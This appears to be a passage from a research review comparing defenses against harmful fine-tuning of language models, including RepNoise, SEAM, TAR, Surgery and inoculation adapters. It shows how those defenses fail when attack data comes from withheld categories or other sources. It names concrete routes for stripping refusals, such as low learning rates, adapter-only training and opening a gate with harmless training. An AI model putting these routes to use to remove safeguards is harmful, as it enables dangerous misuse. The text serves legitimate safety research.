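Rosati and colleagues built RepNoise without data on five kinds of harm (crime, privacy violations, toxic text, violence and sexually explicit content), then attacked it with 1,000 samples of one kind at a time. The table gives harmfulness scores at the highest of their three learning rates (8 × 10⁻⁵) and suppression shares at the highest and the lowest (3 × 10⁻⁵), with p = 0.05. For comparison, the last two rows come from their random split of BeaverTails and from the 1,000-sample attack in their main experiment, which reused the defense's own data.

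| Attack data | Undefended | RepNoise | S, highest rate | S, lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime (withheld) | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Privacy (withheld) | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Toxic text (withheld) | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Violence (withheld) | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Sexually explicit (withheld) | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Random half | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
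| Same samples as the defense | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

For crime, the share at the highest rate is 1 − (0.13 − 0.05)/(0.77 − 0.05) = 0.89, compared with 0.91 when the defense had trained on the attacker's samples. Leaving out a kind of harm seems to have barely weakened RepNoise. The share is 0.90 even for privacy, the outlier among the harmfulness directions in Olmo 3. These results come from one random seed, though, and RepNoise is very sensitive to the seed.

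The row with a score of 0.00 is probably the least informative. That score is lower than the original model's and may come from broken text, like RepNoise's zeros in the sweep of learning rates. In a similar case, an attacked Qwen model answered a question about stealing roadside corn with "corn corn is considered stolen".

Rosati and colleagues write that they withheld five categories of harm and attacked with samples "from that subset", which suggests a single defense built without any of the five. Their wording could also describe five defenses, each built without one category, and the results don't show which they did. The difference matters a good deal because using five defenses would make the test easier. The defense attacked with crime samples would still have trained on violence, and vice versa, and in the Olmo 3 study violence and financial crime belonged to the same tight cluster.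 A single defense would have had to learn from the remaining categories, such as self-harm, animal abuse and misinformation, and scores of 0.12 to 0.14 would then be impressive. The easier test is the safer assumption for anyone relying on the result. Rosati and colleagues also mention no filter for pairs with several labels, so some attack pairs may carry a label that the defense covered.

The result also comes from one model, Llama-2-7b-chat. *Gradient Immunity* reports a rerun of RepNoise on the newer Qwen3-14B, where training on 100 unsafe BeaverTails samples raised attack success from 7% to 38%, compared with only 21.5% after the same training without a defense. RepNoise's settings must be tuned for each model, so poor tuning may explain the failure. Still, transfer between categories matters little on a model where the defense doesn't work.

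Wang and colleagues built SEAM from the first seven BeaverTails categories, of which they name only animal abuse, and attacked it with samples from the other seven. If they followed alphabetical order, they built the defense from animal abuse, child abuse, politics, discrimination, drugs and weapons, financial crime, and hate speech. The attack would then have used misinformation, unethical behavior, privacy violations, self-harm, sexual content, terrorism, and violence. This split would at least keep hate speech and discrimination, whose labels often occur together, in the same half.

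The next table compares this test with their standard one, in which SEAM drew on the whole dataset and the attack used other samples from it. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 100. Ability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. The defended model's ability was 50.9 before the attack.

| Learning rate | Withheld: undefended harmfulness | Withheld: SEAM harmfulness | Withheld: SEAM ability | Standard: undefended harmfulness | Standard: SEAM harmfulness | Standard: SEAM ability |
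|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 27.1 | 11.7 | 49.7 | 47.3 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.5 | 1.5 | 47.7 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 79.2 | 0.0 | 37.3 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.6 | 0.0 | 33.7 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 77.5 | 0.0 | 26.6 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At the lowest rate, the suppression share was clearly lower for the withheld categories. With the undefended model's initial score of 5.0 as p, it was 1 − (11.7 − 5.0)/(27.1 − 5.0) = 0.70, compared with 1.06 in the standard test. The defended model also ended up more harmful in absolute terms than in the standard test, even though the attack with the withheld data was weaker against the undefended model. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since SEAM's score in the standard test had a standard deviation of only 0.7 over 20 seeds. However, the withheld test appears to be a single run, and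 its results might vary more.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10 while its ability score stays above 30. By that rule, the attack at the lowest rate succeeded when categories were withheld, with a harmfulness score of 11.7 and an ability score of 49.7. They still conclude that SEAM remains effective in unseen domains. That conclusion holds for the four higher rates, but an attacker would choose the lowest one.

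The score of 11.7 could overstate or understate the harm. The classifier that produced it tends to react to affirmative phrases such as "yes" or "sure". When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o check the answers from their standard test, it labeled a smaller share harmful than the classifier did at every rate where the classifier's score was substantial (for example, 2.0 from GPT-4o against 5.5 from the classifier). Some of the 11.7 may therefore come from answers that open agreeably but contain nothing useful.

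However, they measured harmfulness on the BeaverTails test questions and don't mention restricting these to the withheld categories. If half the questions concerned covered harms and the model's answers to those stayed at 3.8, SEAM's score before the attack, the average on the withheld half would be 19.6. Rosati and colleagues also evaluated on unseen BeaverTails questions without saying that they matched the questions to the attack, so their average could hide a similar difference.

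### Refusal and collapse

SEAM's scores of zero at the three highest rates are no evidence that the model still refused. After the strongest attack, the defended model's ability had fallen from 50.9 to 26.6, close to the score expected from guessing on tests that mostly offer four options. The same attack left the undefended model at 48.9, so SEAM caused the collapse, as Wang and colleagues intended.

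Training on the withheld categories, self-harm and terrorism, damaged the defended model more than the undefended one, which is evidence that the collapse mechanism transfers. Gradients from the withheld categories must have overlapped with those from the sampled harms enough to cause the same damage, unless any sufficiently strong training triggers the collapse.

Wang and colleagues have some evidence that the trap is not that broad. After training on harmless Alpaca text at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the defended model's ability score was 51.5. They also trained an adapter for three epochs on 2,000 harmless prompts that sound sensitive, and the score rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Both runs were gentler than the attacks that caused collapse, since the first used a moderate learning rate and the second left most of the weights unchanged. A stricter control would train all the weights on harmless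 text at 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The row for 5 × 10⁻⁵ is the best evidence of real resistance. The undefended model scored 78.5 for harmfulness, while the defended model scored 1.5 and kept an ability score of 47.7. But a model can pick the right options in a multiple-choice test and still write poor answers, so one would want to read some of the defended model's replies before calling them refusals.

The withheld categories also seem to have triggered collapse a little more slowly. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the defended model lost 3.2 points of ability, compared with 8.2 in the standard test, and at 10⁻⁴ it kept 33.7 points, compared with 25.8. At 8 × 10⁻⁵ the order was reversed by two points. An attacker needs a learning rate that weakens refusals without reducing ability. For the withheld categories, such a rate seems to exist around 2 × 10⁻⁵. Wang and colleagues tested nothing between that rate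 and 5 × 10⁻⁵, a range that an attacker with open weights could search.

### New samples without new categories

Other defenses have results only for new examples of the kinds of harm they were built from. In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, security vectors built from 100 examples protected Llama-2-7b-chat against training on 1,000 other examples. Without the vectors, this training raised the average harmfulness rating from 1.02 to 4.09 on a five-point scale. With them, the rating ended at 1.06, a suppression share of 0.99, even though the researchers trained the protected model for more epochs.

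The sets of 100 and 1,000 examples don't overlap, but the researchers picked both from the most harmful examples in the same red-teaming collection and didn't deliberately leave any topic out of either set. They varied the evaluation prompts, using 100 other red-teaming questions and two sets from elsewhere. On one of the outside sets, about hateful speech, the unprotected model scored 3.99 and the protected one 1.11. The protected model's refusals held up on prompts from another source, but this result doesn't show what would happen if the attacker's data came from another source.

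One attack in the same paper did differ in kind, using Qi and colleagues' ten innocent "absolutely obedient agent" examples. These raised the unprotected model's rating to 4.12, while the model with security vectors stayed at 1.02. The protected model learned to call itself the obedient agent but still refused to explain shoplifting. The adapter already made the model compliant during training, so the model mainly had the new name left to learn. This supports the idea that security vectors protect against unlocking in general, though the evidence is a single attack with ten examples.

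The vectors' protection also depends on training settings. In a test with only 20 harmful prompts, the model became more harmful at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻³, five times the rate used to build the vectors. A new set of vectors built at the higher rate restored the protection. A provider can choose the rate in its own service and build the vectors to match. Rosati and colleagues got much weaker results on BeaverTails, but these may understate how well the method works, because the team left out the second stage of building the vectors, which the original paper described in too little detail.

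*Gradient Immunity* measures whether its gate would block unseen samples, not whether an attack using them fails. The gate compares a ratio, r, with a threshold. On Qwen3-14B, r tended to be lower for 100 unsafe BeaverTails samples that were not used to compute the null space than for harmless samples. This suggests generalization within one distribution, but r was measured on the released model, before anyone had changed the weights.

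The gate may stop working once training begins, because training on samples that get past it can gradually cause it to miss others. The paper's main text describes a test of this problem in which a small fraction of harmful samples from another distribution gets past the gate. The appendix, however, describes training on harmless data from a shifted distribution, with the threshold fixed. The results for Qwen3-14B follow.

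| Training after release | Harmless samples let through | Harmful samples blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | 79% | 100% |
| Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 78% | 100% |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 59% | 100% |
| Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% | 0% |

At the highest rate the gate stopped blocking anything, although no harmful sample had escaped. An attacker could therefore train on harmless text at a high rate until the gate opens, then switch to harmful data. It is unclear whether the model would still be useful by then, because the appendix reports only how often the gate passed or blocked samples. The test also doesn't measure what a few escaped harmful samples would do.

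More recent defenses have also mostly been tested on unseen samples rather than unseen categories. *Antibody* (2026), which presents a defense that weakens the influence of harmful gradients, uses the same attack samples and evaluation questions that Nguyen and colleagues used for BECON. The questions cover all 14 BeaverTails categories, and neither paper describes withholding any category from the defense.

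### What the categories have in common

The BeaverTails categories share both a source of questions and Alpaca-7B's way of answering. A typical harmful answer begins by agreeing, for example with "Here are some tips", whether the subject is pickpocketing or poison. SEAM's scores, like RepNoise's, come from a classifier trained on BeaverTails. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) treats the distance between categories as small. It takes unethical behavior as the familiar category and classes sexual content, drugs, discrimination and hate speech as only "near" out-of-distribution.

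Suppose a defense blocks a fraction a of an attack's effect when it covers the category, and a fraction w of that protection depends on features common to all BeaverTails categories. It then blocks a fraction wa of the effect when the category is withheld. RepNoise blocked 0.91 of the effect for covered samples and 0.89 for crime when that category was withheld, so w is about 0.98, and nearly all of its protection would depend on the common features.

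The experiment can't show whether the common part was refusal or Alpaca-7B's way of writing. If it was refusal, the protection should carry over to other harmful data, which would fit the finding in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* that general harmful data weakened refusals of requests for malicious code. If it was the writing style, an attacker could get past the defense by training on answers from another source. RepNoise failed against answers to HEx-PHI questions, which suggests that something besides the topic mattered a good deal.

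It would help to separate the two explanations if a researcher had another model rewrite the attack answers for one covered and one withheld category, keeping the content but changing the length, layout and tone. If the defense then failed on both categories, it had depended on style, but if it held on both, shared refusal features would be the better explanation. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) argues that a finite sample represents a harmful capability only in part. It therefore calls for a broader change, replacing the defender's harmful data with an independently collected set while keeping the attack method fixed. Withholding a category from BeaverTails doesn't meet this standard, because the same people collected both parts in the same way.

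*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) varies both the harm category and the dataset, but it tests pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, rather than a defense against fine-tuning. The researchers chose the weights using one category of harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used dataset, and tested the pruned model on a different category from HEx-PHI. They used a judge model to find requests with several labels, removed those that belonged to both categories, and checked the result by hand. They also required at least 50 examples for pruning, because pruning with fewer often damaged the model's general usefulness.

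The paper concludes that different types of harm share a mechanism for generating harmful answers. This makes the refusal explanation more plausible, or at least the idea that harms have something in common besides the peculiarities of one dataset. However, the test measures how the pruned model behaves, and an attacker who trains it further might restore the mechanism or find another way to produce harmful answers. The test splits the data more cleanly than the withheld-category tests of RepNoise and SEAM.

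A defender could reply that real attack data also share these features. BeaverTails is free to download, and someone who wants to remove a model's refusals has little reason to write 1,000 examples by hand. Researchers have repeatedly used Anthropic's red-teaming data, and an attacker might well do the same. Attackers who make their own data will probably have a language model write the answers, which tend to resemble one another. On this view, a defense that covers the popular public datasets also covers many real attacks, even if their topics differ.

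This argument is reasonable for a hosted service, since much of the harmful data a provider sees may come from careless customers or from people using whatever data is easy to find. It is weaker for open weights, because one attacker with unusual data can break the defense and publish the resulting model for everyone else. Alpaca-7B is also a small model from 2023 that gives short answers, so an attacker who wants detailed instructions has a reason to train on other data.

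## Results when the dataset, task or trait changes

RepNoise worked against withheld BeaverTails categories, but not against harmful questions from another source or on another task. Some defenses that a provider applies during training work better on data from a new source, but only if the defense supplies the same trait as the training data.

### Another set of harmful questions

HEx-PHI contains harmful questions in 11 categories, such as economic harm, physical harm and malware, but no answers. Rosati and colleagues generated refusals with the original Llama-2-7b-chat and harmful answers with a copy they had already attacked using BeaverTails, then checked both sets by hand. The attack trained on 100 of the questions for 25 epochs in batches of 64, or about 50 updates, with a learning rate that started at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and gradually fell.

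| Construction data for RepNoise | Attack data | Harmfulness after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 100 BeaverTails samples | 0.06 |
| BeaverTails | 100 HEx-PHI samples | 0.74 |
| BeaverTails, then 230 other HEx-PHI samples | 100 HEx-PHI samples | 0.01 |

The paper gives no score for an undefended model after the HEx-PHI attack, so the exact suppression share is unknown, but it can't be high. In the tests with withheld categories, the undefended model never scored above 0.81. If the HEx-PHI attack had also raised its score to 0.81, the share would be 1 − (0.74 − 0.05)/(0.81 − 0.05) = 0.09. If the undefended model had scored lower, the share would be smaller.

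The attack with 100 BeaverTails samples is a matched control that uses the same defense, training software, sample size and number of epochs. It rules out the attack procedure as the sole cause of the failure. The procedure was a plausible cause because the main RepNoise experiments used different training code and made only one pass over a much larger set. But if 25 passes over a small set were enough to break RepNoise, the BeaverTails samples should have broken it too.

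The control doesn't show that RepNoise resisted anything, though. An attack with 100 BeaverTails samples had barely affected the undefended model, which also ended at 0.06. If the control used the same attack, as the paper's description suggests, the defended model scored no better than the undefended one. The HEx-PHI samples might then make a stronger attack on any model, possibly because a copy of Llama-2-7b-chat wrote their answers, which the same model may learn more easily than answers from Alpaca-7B.

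The run with the extended defense is some evidence against this explanation, because RepNoise stopped the HEx-PHI attack once its construction data included similar questions. Leaving those questions out lowered the suppression share by (0.74 − 0.01)/(0.81 − 0.05) = 0.96, or more if the undefended model would have ended below 0.81. But the extension's much higher learning rate may account for part of the difference, because RepNoise is very sensitive to this setting. In a separate BeaverTails check, doubling the defense's learning rate raised the score after the strongest attack from 0.12 to 0.74. The extended defense's final score of 0.01 is also below the original model's score, so it could come from broken text. A better comparison would extend a second copy of the defense with 230 more BeaverTails samples at the same high learning rate, then attack both copies with HEx-PHI.

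Even if the failure was one of transfer, the result can't show which change caused it, because the attack changed the source of the questions, their format and some of the categories at once. The style of the answers is a less likely cause than it first appears, because the model that wrote them had just been trained on BeaverTails answers. The new categories were probably a small part of the attack. If all 11 categories are the same size, about nine of the 100 questions concerned malware. Nine could still be enough, since Qi and colleagues broke Llama-2-7b-Chat's refusals with ten examples. To help separate these causes, one could repeat the attack using only the categories that HEx-PHI shares with BeaverTails, and separately using BeaverTails questions rewritten in HEx-PHI's format.

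The result also comes from a single run. With an unlucky seed, RepNoise can fail even against BeaverTails data, so a score of 0.74 could reflect the seed rather than unfamiliar data. The HEx-PHI result still matters for anyone relying on RepNoise, because Rosati and colleagues call the shift slight and an attacker could easily make a larger one.

Two other tests used datasets without explicitly harmful answers and a version of RepNoise with different settings. A GPT-4 judge rated the results from 1 to 5. Training on the ten "absolutely obedient agent" examples raised the undefended model's score from 1.02 to 4.2 and the defended model's to 3.4, for a suppression share of 0.25. Training on 52,002 harmless Alpaca examples raised the scores to 1.68 and 2.13 respectively, for a share of −0.68. The paper counts both as successful defenses, which seems too generous, especially since security vectors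 fully withstood the same ten examples.

### Tests that stay within BeaverTails

The main results for several other defenses vary the harmless dataset but not the source of the harmful attack data. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) built Booster with 5,000 harmful samples from the filtered BeaverTails data. Their attacks mixed other harmful BeaverTails samples into harmless datasets for tasks such as sentiment classification and math. They state that the harmful data for the defense and the attacks come from the same distribution. Varying the harmless datasets tests whether Booster works alongside different customer tasks, but gives no evidence about different kinds of harm.

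CTRAP's main experiments are limited in the same way, because all the harmful samples come from the distribution that the defense had seen. Yi and colleagues did vary the strength of the attack a good deal, using between 100 and 500 purely harmful samples, and also mixtures in which 5 to 25% of the samples were harmful.

Qi and colleagues found weaknesses in TAR, but none of their attacks used hazardous text on the same subject from an unfamiliar source. Huang and colleagues call the attacks that defeated TAR and RepNoise corner cases. That may be fair for a hosted service, but an attacker with open weights can search for such cases and needs only one.

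Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, did use new datasets, but only for the evaluation prompts. Surgery works during a customer's fine-tuning and changes how the model distributes attention. A language model has many attention heads, each of which determines how much every token draws on the others. Many heads give a large share of their weight to one token, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink. Liu and colleagues measured this share for harmful answers and for refusals, and defined the difference for head h as its sink divergence dₕ. Surgery then minimizes

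ℓ_customer + λ · mean over h of max(0, dₕ)

so a head incurs a penalty if it gives the sink more weight on harmful answers than on refusals. Both the harmful answers and the refusals come from the filtered BeaverTails collection, as does the attack data.

In the standard attack on Llama-3-8B, 100 of 1,000 training samples were harmful and the rest were math problems. The table shows the percentage of answers that were harmful after the attack.

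| Evaluation prompts | No defense | Surgery | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 27.60% | 8.90% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 28.75% | 9.50% | 67% |
| SORRY-Bench | 30.91% | 12.95% | 58% |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are separate collections of harmful requests, so the model's better behavior wasn't confined to questions like those in BeaverTails. A defense that preserved a general tendency to refuse would produce this result. But the attacker trained on the same distribution that Surgery had used to set its penalty. Training on other data, such as HEx-PHI answers, might weaken refusals without changing the attention pattern that Surgery penalizes.

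Some of the reduction also occurs without harmful training data. When the customer's data contained only math problems, 15.1% of the undefended model's answers to BeaverTails questions were harmful, compared with 5.5% for the model defended with Surgery. Adding the harmful samples raised the rate by 12.5 points without the defense and by 3.4 points with it. Liu and colleagues don't report this breakdown for HarmBench or SORRY-Bench.

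### From harmful answers to toxic continuations

A larger change is to give the model a different task. In the toxicity test, the model receives an unfinished sentence with an instruction to continue it, and the attacker trains it on toxic continuations. Rosati and colleagues trained the model for four epochs on 351 samples from DecodingTrust, a benchmark for the trustworthiness of language models, and used Perspective API to rate the toxicity of its output. They tested each version of RepNoise against both tasks. The table shows the scores at three learning rates, with suppression shares in parentheses.

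| Construction data | Attack data | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Toxic text | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Toxic text | Toxic text | 0.00 (2.50) | 0.05 (1.38) | 0.07 (1.36) |
| BeaverTails | Toxic text | 0.63 (−1.44) | 0.65 (0.18) | 0.68 (0.06) |
| None | BeaverTails | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 0.13 (0.81) | 0.10 (0.93) | 0.11 (0.91) |
| Toxic text | BeaverTails | 0.05 (1.00) | 0.43 (0.44) | 0.64 (0.14) |

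The undefended model's toxicity before the attack was 0.24. At the highest learning rate, the defense built from BeaverTails has a suppression share of 1 − (0.68 − 0.24)/(0.71 − 0.24) = 0.06 against toxic text. At the lowest rate, the share is 1 − (0.63 − 0.24)/(0.40 − 0.24) = −1.44, because toxicity after the attack was more than twice as far above 0.24 with the defense as without it. The small denominator exaggerates the difference somewhat, but toxicity was still much higher with the defense (0.63) than without it (0.40).

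The defender would have seen no warning in the model's behavior before the attack. The BeaverTails version started with a toxicity of 0.15, lower than the original model's 0.24, so a developer who tested only the released model would have concluded that the defense had also made it less toxic.

The share may be negative because RepNoise also trains the model on safe answers. Extra refusal training alone had a similar effect in the main BeaverTails experiment. If the noise and ascent terms affect only representations of harmful answers, they may not affect toxic continuations, and only the side effects of the safe training would remain. The noise term could also be the cause. Without gradient ascent, RepNoise left the model at 0.77 after the weakest BeaverTails attack, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model, and Rosati and colleagues suggest that adding noise may make representations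 easier to retrain. Neither explanation has been tested directly on toxic text, and the result could partly reflect an unlucky seed.

Protection transferred better from toxic text to BeaverTails than the reverse. The defense built from toxic text completely suppressed the weakest BeaverTails attack and prevented 44% of the effect of the middle one, but only 14% of the effect of the strongest. It used 351 samples, compared with 10,000 for the BeaverTails version. These results alone don't show that toxic text represents harm more broadly than harmful answers do.

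However, the two versions also had different settings. The toxic-text version gave the noise term a weight of 4, compared with 0.001 for BeaverTails, and made four passes over its data instead of one. Stronger noise could well spread to more of the model's representations, including some that harmful answers need. Finding out whether the data or the settings caused the asymmetry would require building both versions with the same settings and number of samples. Whatever the cause, an attacker can use the highest learning rate, at which little protection carried over in either direction.

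One would expect these results from RepNoise's loss. Rosati and colleagues conclude that defenders must collect samples from every domain in which they want to prevent harmful training. This is hard to do because, as they concede, defenders are unlikely to have data that overlap much with an attacker's.

### Another source for the same trait

Defenses that supply an unwanted trait during training depend less on the source of their data. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained each adapter on one set of conversations and then used it while fine-tuning the model on another. In one experiment, they trained an adapter on 5,000 ordinary conversations whose answers a language model had rewritten to be flagrantly misaligned. With that adapter attached, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French, aiming to teach it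 to answer in French without making it broadly misaligned.

Including a wanted trait makes this a better test than measuring only the unwanted trait, because a method that blocked all learning would fail it. Riché and colleagues measure success as the relative reduction in the unwanted trait compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which is the same as the suppression share. They also built adapters from the same source as the training data, using versions of the answers that showed only the unwanted trait. These adapters did not suppress the trait significantly better than adapters built from a different source.

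This result compares well with RepNoise's failure on HEx-PHI, but the test was easier in one respect, because the adapter had learned misalignment from varied conversations and was then tested against training data on a single subject. A defender will often have examples of only a few harms and face an attacker who chooses a different one. A harder test would build the adapter only from dangerous sports advice and then fine-tune the model on reckless financial advice. Riché and colleagues acknowledge that they used highly diverse data for the adapters and leave the effect of diversity to future work.

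Changing the trait mattered more than changing the source. As a control, the researchers trained a model on misaligned financial advice with an adapter for an unrelated trait attached, such as writing in capital letters. These adapters still reduced the unwanted trait in several experiments, but significantly less than adapters for that trait did. An adapter with random weights of the same overall size did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Even the unrelated adapters' partial effect may not be real suppression. The model may learn to show the bad behavior only when the adapter is attached, so the behavior disappears once the adapter is removed.

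### A general villain or a specific fault

If a defense has to supply the right trait, a defender might hope that a sufficiently general one covers many harms. Riché and colleagues tried general and specific descriptions in two other methods. Inoculation prompting puts an instruction to misbehave in the training prompts and omits it afterwards. Preventative steering can use a vector made from the same instruction. For each kind of emergent misalignment, they used three instructions:

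- a specific one, such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice."
- a general one, "You are a malicious, evil assistant."
- a general one about a villain, "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

The overall comparison uses whichever instruction worked best in each experiment, so the averages don't show whether the villain instruction beat the specific description. Some indirect signs suggest that general descriptions have an advantage. Earlier work by Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation prompts work better when they produce the unwanted behavior more strongly. The villain instruction produced the most misalignment of ten rewordings of the "malicious, evil" one. Before any fine-tuning, the models often refused to act on the specific instructions or the original general one.

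A similar problem arose in making the steering vectors. The usual procedure compares answers that show a trait with answers that don't, and discards pairs without a clear contrast. For bad medical and financial advice, the specific instructions left too few pairs, so the researchers had to relax the filter. The two general instructions left enough pairs. A villain description may therefore be more practical for a model that refuses specific misconduct, but this does not show that its protection transfers further.

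As with the other prompts, training with the villain prompt left models in which seemingly harmless system prompts could bring the misalignment back, for example because they resembled the original instruction in form. This happened far less often with inoculation adapters. But models trained with adapters could still show the unwanted trait when a prompt directly asked for it, and so, to a lesser extent, could models trained only on safe data. Riché and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning weakens refusals regardless of the method. If so, an adapter that prevents broad misalignment could still leave a model that complies with harmful requests, which is what matters in harmful fine-tuning.

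### What steering does to refusals

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that teach either hallucination or sycophancy, and used preventative steering against the same trait. They measured the models' compliance with harmful requests directly, using HarmBench. The table compares attack success without steering and at the highest steering strength.

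| Model | Hallucination, no steering | Hallucination, steering | Sycophancy, no steering | Sycophancy, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 48% | 48% |

Training on hallucinations seems to have severely weakened refusals, and steering against hallucination prevented much of this damage. The paper doesn't give the original models' success rates on HarmBench, but if they were zero, the suppression shares would be 0.64, 0.94 and 0.93. A higher starting rate would make the shares larger, provided it was below the rate without steering.

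The side effect was much larger than the intended effect. At the same steering strength, hallucination scores were still 94.6% for Llama, 77.3% for the smaller Qwen model and 70.0% for the larger one. Perhaps the vector represents a general tendency to answer rather than decline, since a model can avoid making something up by saying it doesn't know. Tang and colleagues suggest only that these vectors may overlap with refusal behavior.

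Sycophancy steering gave no such protection. Its effects on refusals were small on HarmBench and varied by model and benchmark. For the larger Qwen model, HarmBench results did not change, but compliance with unsafe requests in XSTest, another safety benchmark, rose from 42% to 59%. With hallucination steering, attack success on HarmBench was close to zero, but compliance with XSTest's unsafe requests leveled off at roughly 25 to 30% on the smaller Qwen model and 37 to 43% on the larger one.

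In the notation S(i, j, k), i is the defense's trait, j is the training data's trait and k is the evaluation. The audit changes only k, while Riché and colleagues' unrelated adapters change only i. Hallucination steering therefore protected refusals against training on hallucinations, but this does not show that it would protect them against an attacker who trains on harmful answers. One could test that by adding the hallucination vector while fine-tuning on BeaverTails, with several seeds because each result in the audit comes from a single run. Llama would need particular care, because its attack success fell to 14.5% at an intermediate steering strength and rose again to 22.0% at the highest.

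## Results for new capabilities and combined harms

RepNoise and the steering methods were tested against attackers who fine-tuned the model on complete examples of behavior it was already capable of. An attacker could also teach the model something it doesn't know, train it on the parts of a harm separately, or use reinforcement learning instead of example answers. Researchers have tested reinforcement learning directly, but the evidence on new skills is mostly indirect, and the main defense papers contain no evidence on harms assembled from parts.

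### Safeguards for separate fields

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to make three separate models, one each for biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. They attacked the biosecurity model in 26 ways and each of the others in 24, training for 500 steps and repeating every attack with three seeds. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that borders on hazardous, where guessing gives 25%.

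| Field | No defense | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack | TAR, after the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 68% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 38% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 36% |

Some attacks worked much better than average. The biosecurity model regained an average of 22% of its lost advantage over guessing ((35.2 − 25)/(70.5 − 25)), but the worst attack restored about 95%. In the other two fields, the worst attack restored a little over half. In every field, training only an adapter was the most damaging attack or tied for it.

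All 74 attacks used either harmless text or hazardous text from the model's own field. None trained the biosecurity model on hazardous chemistry or the chemistry model on hacking, so there is no direct evidence on whether the defenses transfer between fields. Testing this would take fairly little work because the three models and their datasets already exist.

Harmless fine-tuning on economics texts provides indirect evidence. It raised accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% for the biosecurity model and from 58.6% to 62.8% for the chemistry model, while accuracy on hazardous questions hardly changed. TAR evidently lets a model learn outside the safeguarded field, so the biosecurity model might also be able to learn hazardous chemistry. But the economics fine-tuning used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the lowest rate in TAR's simulated biosecurity attacks. At that rate,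 the biosecurity model also relearned biology, reaching 60% accuracy. The safeguard might still resist a chemistry attack at a higher rate, possibly by making the model collapse, since general accuracy was also low wherever TAR kept hazardous accuracy low after an attack.

Within biology, TAR withstood a new source of data. Two of the real attacks used a collection of hazardous biology that the simulated attackers had not trained on, and both left accuracy at 24%. This is direct evidence of transfer to another dataset, and a better result than RepNoise's against HEx-PHI. However, both attacks used learning rates from the simulations and updated all the weights. On familiar text, attacks with a lower learning rate reached about 60% accuracy and attacks with adapters reached 62 to 68%. An attacker with new data could use those settings too. Tamirisa and colleagues did not run this test for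 chemistry or cybersecurity because they found no equally good unseen dataset for either.

The version of TAR that protects refusals did much worse on new data. Its simulated attackers trained on harmful answers from one public collection, while the real attackers trained on 541 harmful conversations from another. After fine-tuning, average attack success on HarmBench was 72.5% for the ordinary model and 63.9% for the defended one. With the ordinary model's starting rate of 14.7% as p, the suppression share is 1 − (63.9 − 14.7)/(72.5 − 14.7) = 0.15. Without a matched attack using the original collection, it is unclear whether the change of data caused the weak result.

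These figures come from the final paper, which corrects a 2024 version. In the earlier version, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. They later discovered that the instruction data meant to preserve general ability contained a significant amount of hazardous text. They think this text caused a weakness to certain prompts that Qi and colleagues had exposed, and they no longer saw it after cleaning the data and retraining. A software library had also overridden their random seeds, so the attacks presented examples only in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. After they fixed this, the attacker's loss stayed high for 500 steps but varied a good deal afterwards, and in the final paper they claim resistance only to hundreds of steps. Between the two versions, average accuracy after attack rose from 31.3% to 35.2% in biosecurity and changed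 by less than a percentage point in the other fields, though the attacks were somewhat different.

### Knowledge the model never had

Llama had learned the hazardous material in pretraining, TAR suppressed it, and the attacks brought it back, so even TAR's results don't show how hard it is to teach a model something new. Testing that would require a model that had never learned the material.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data, using 550 billion tokens of text for each. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier in the last phase of training to keep documents that the keywords had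 flagged by mistake.

The attack fine-tuned these models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted it more than ten times as long as existing defenses applied after pretraining. One of those defenses, circuit breaking, pushes a model's activations on harmful text away from their original directions. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore any hazardous knowledge to the filtered models.

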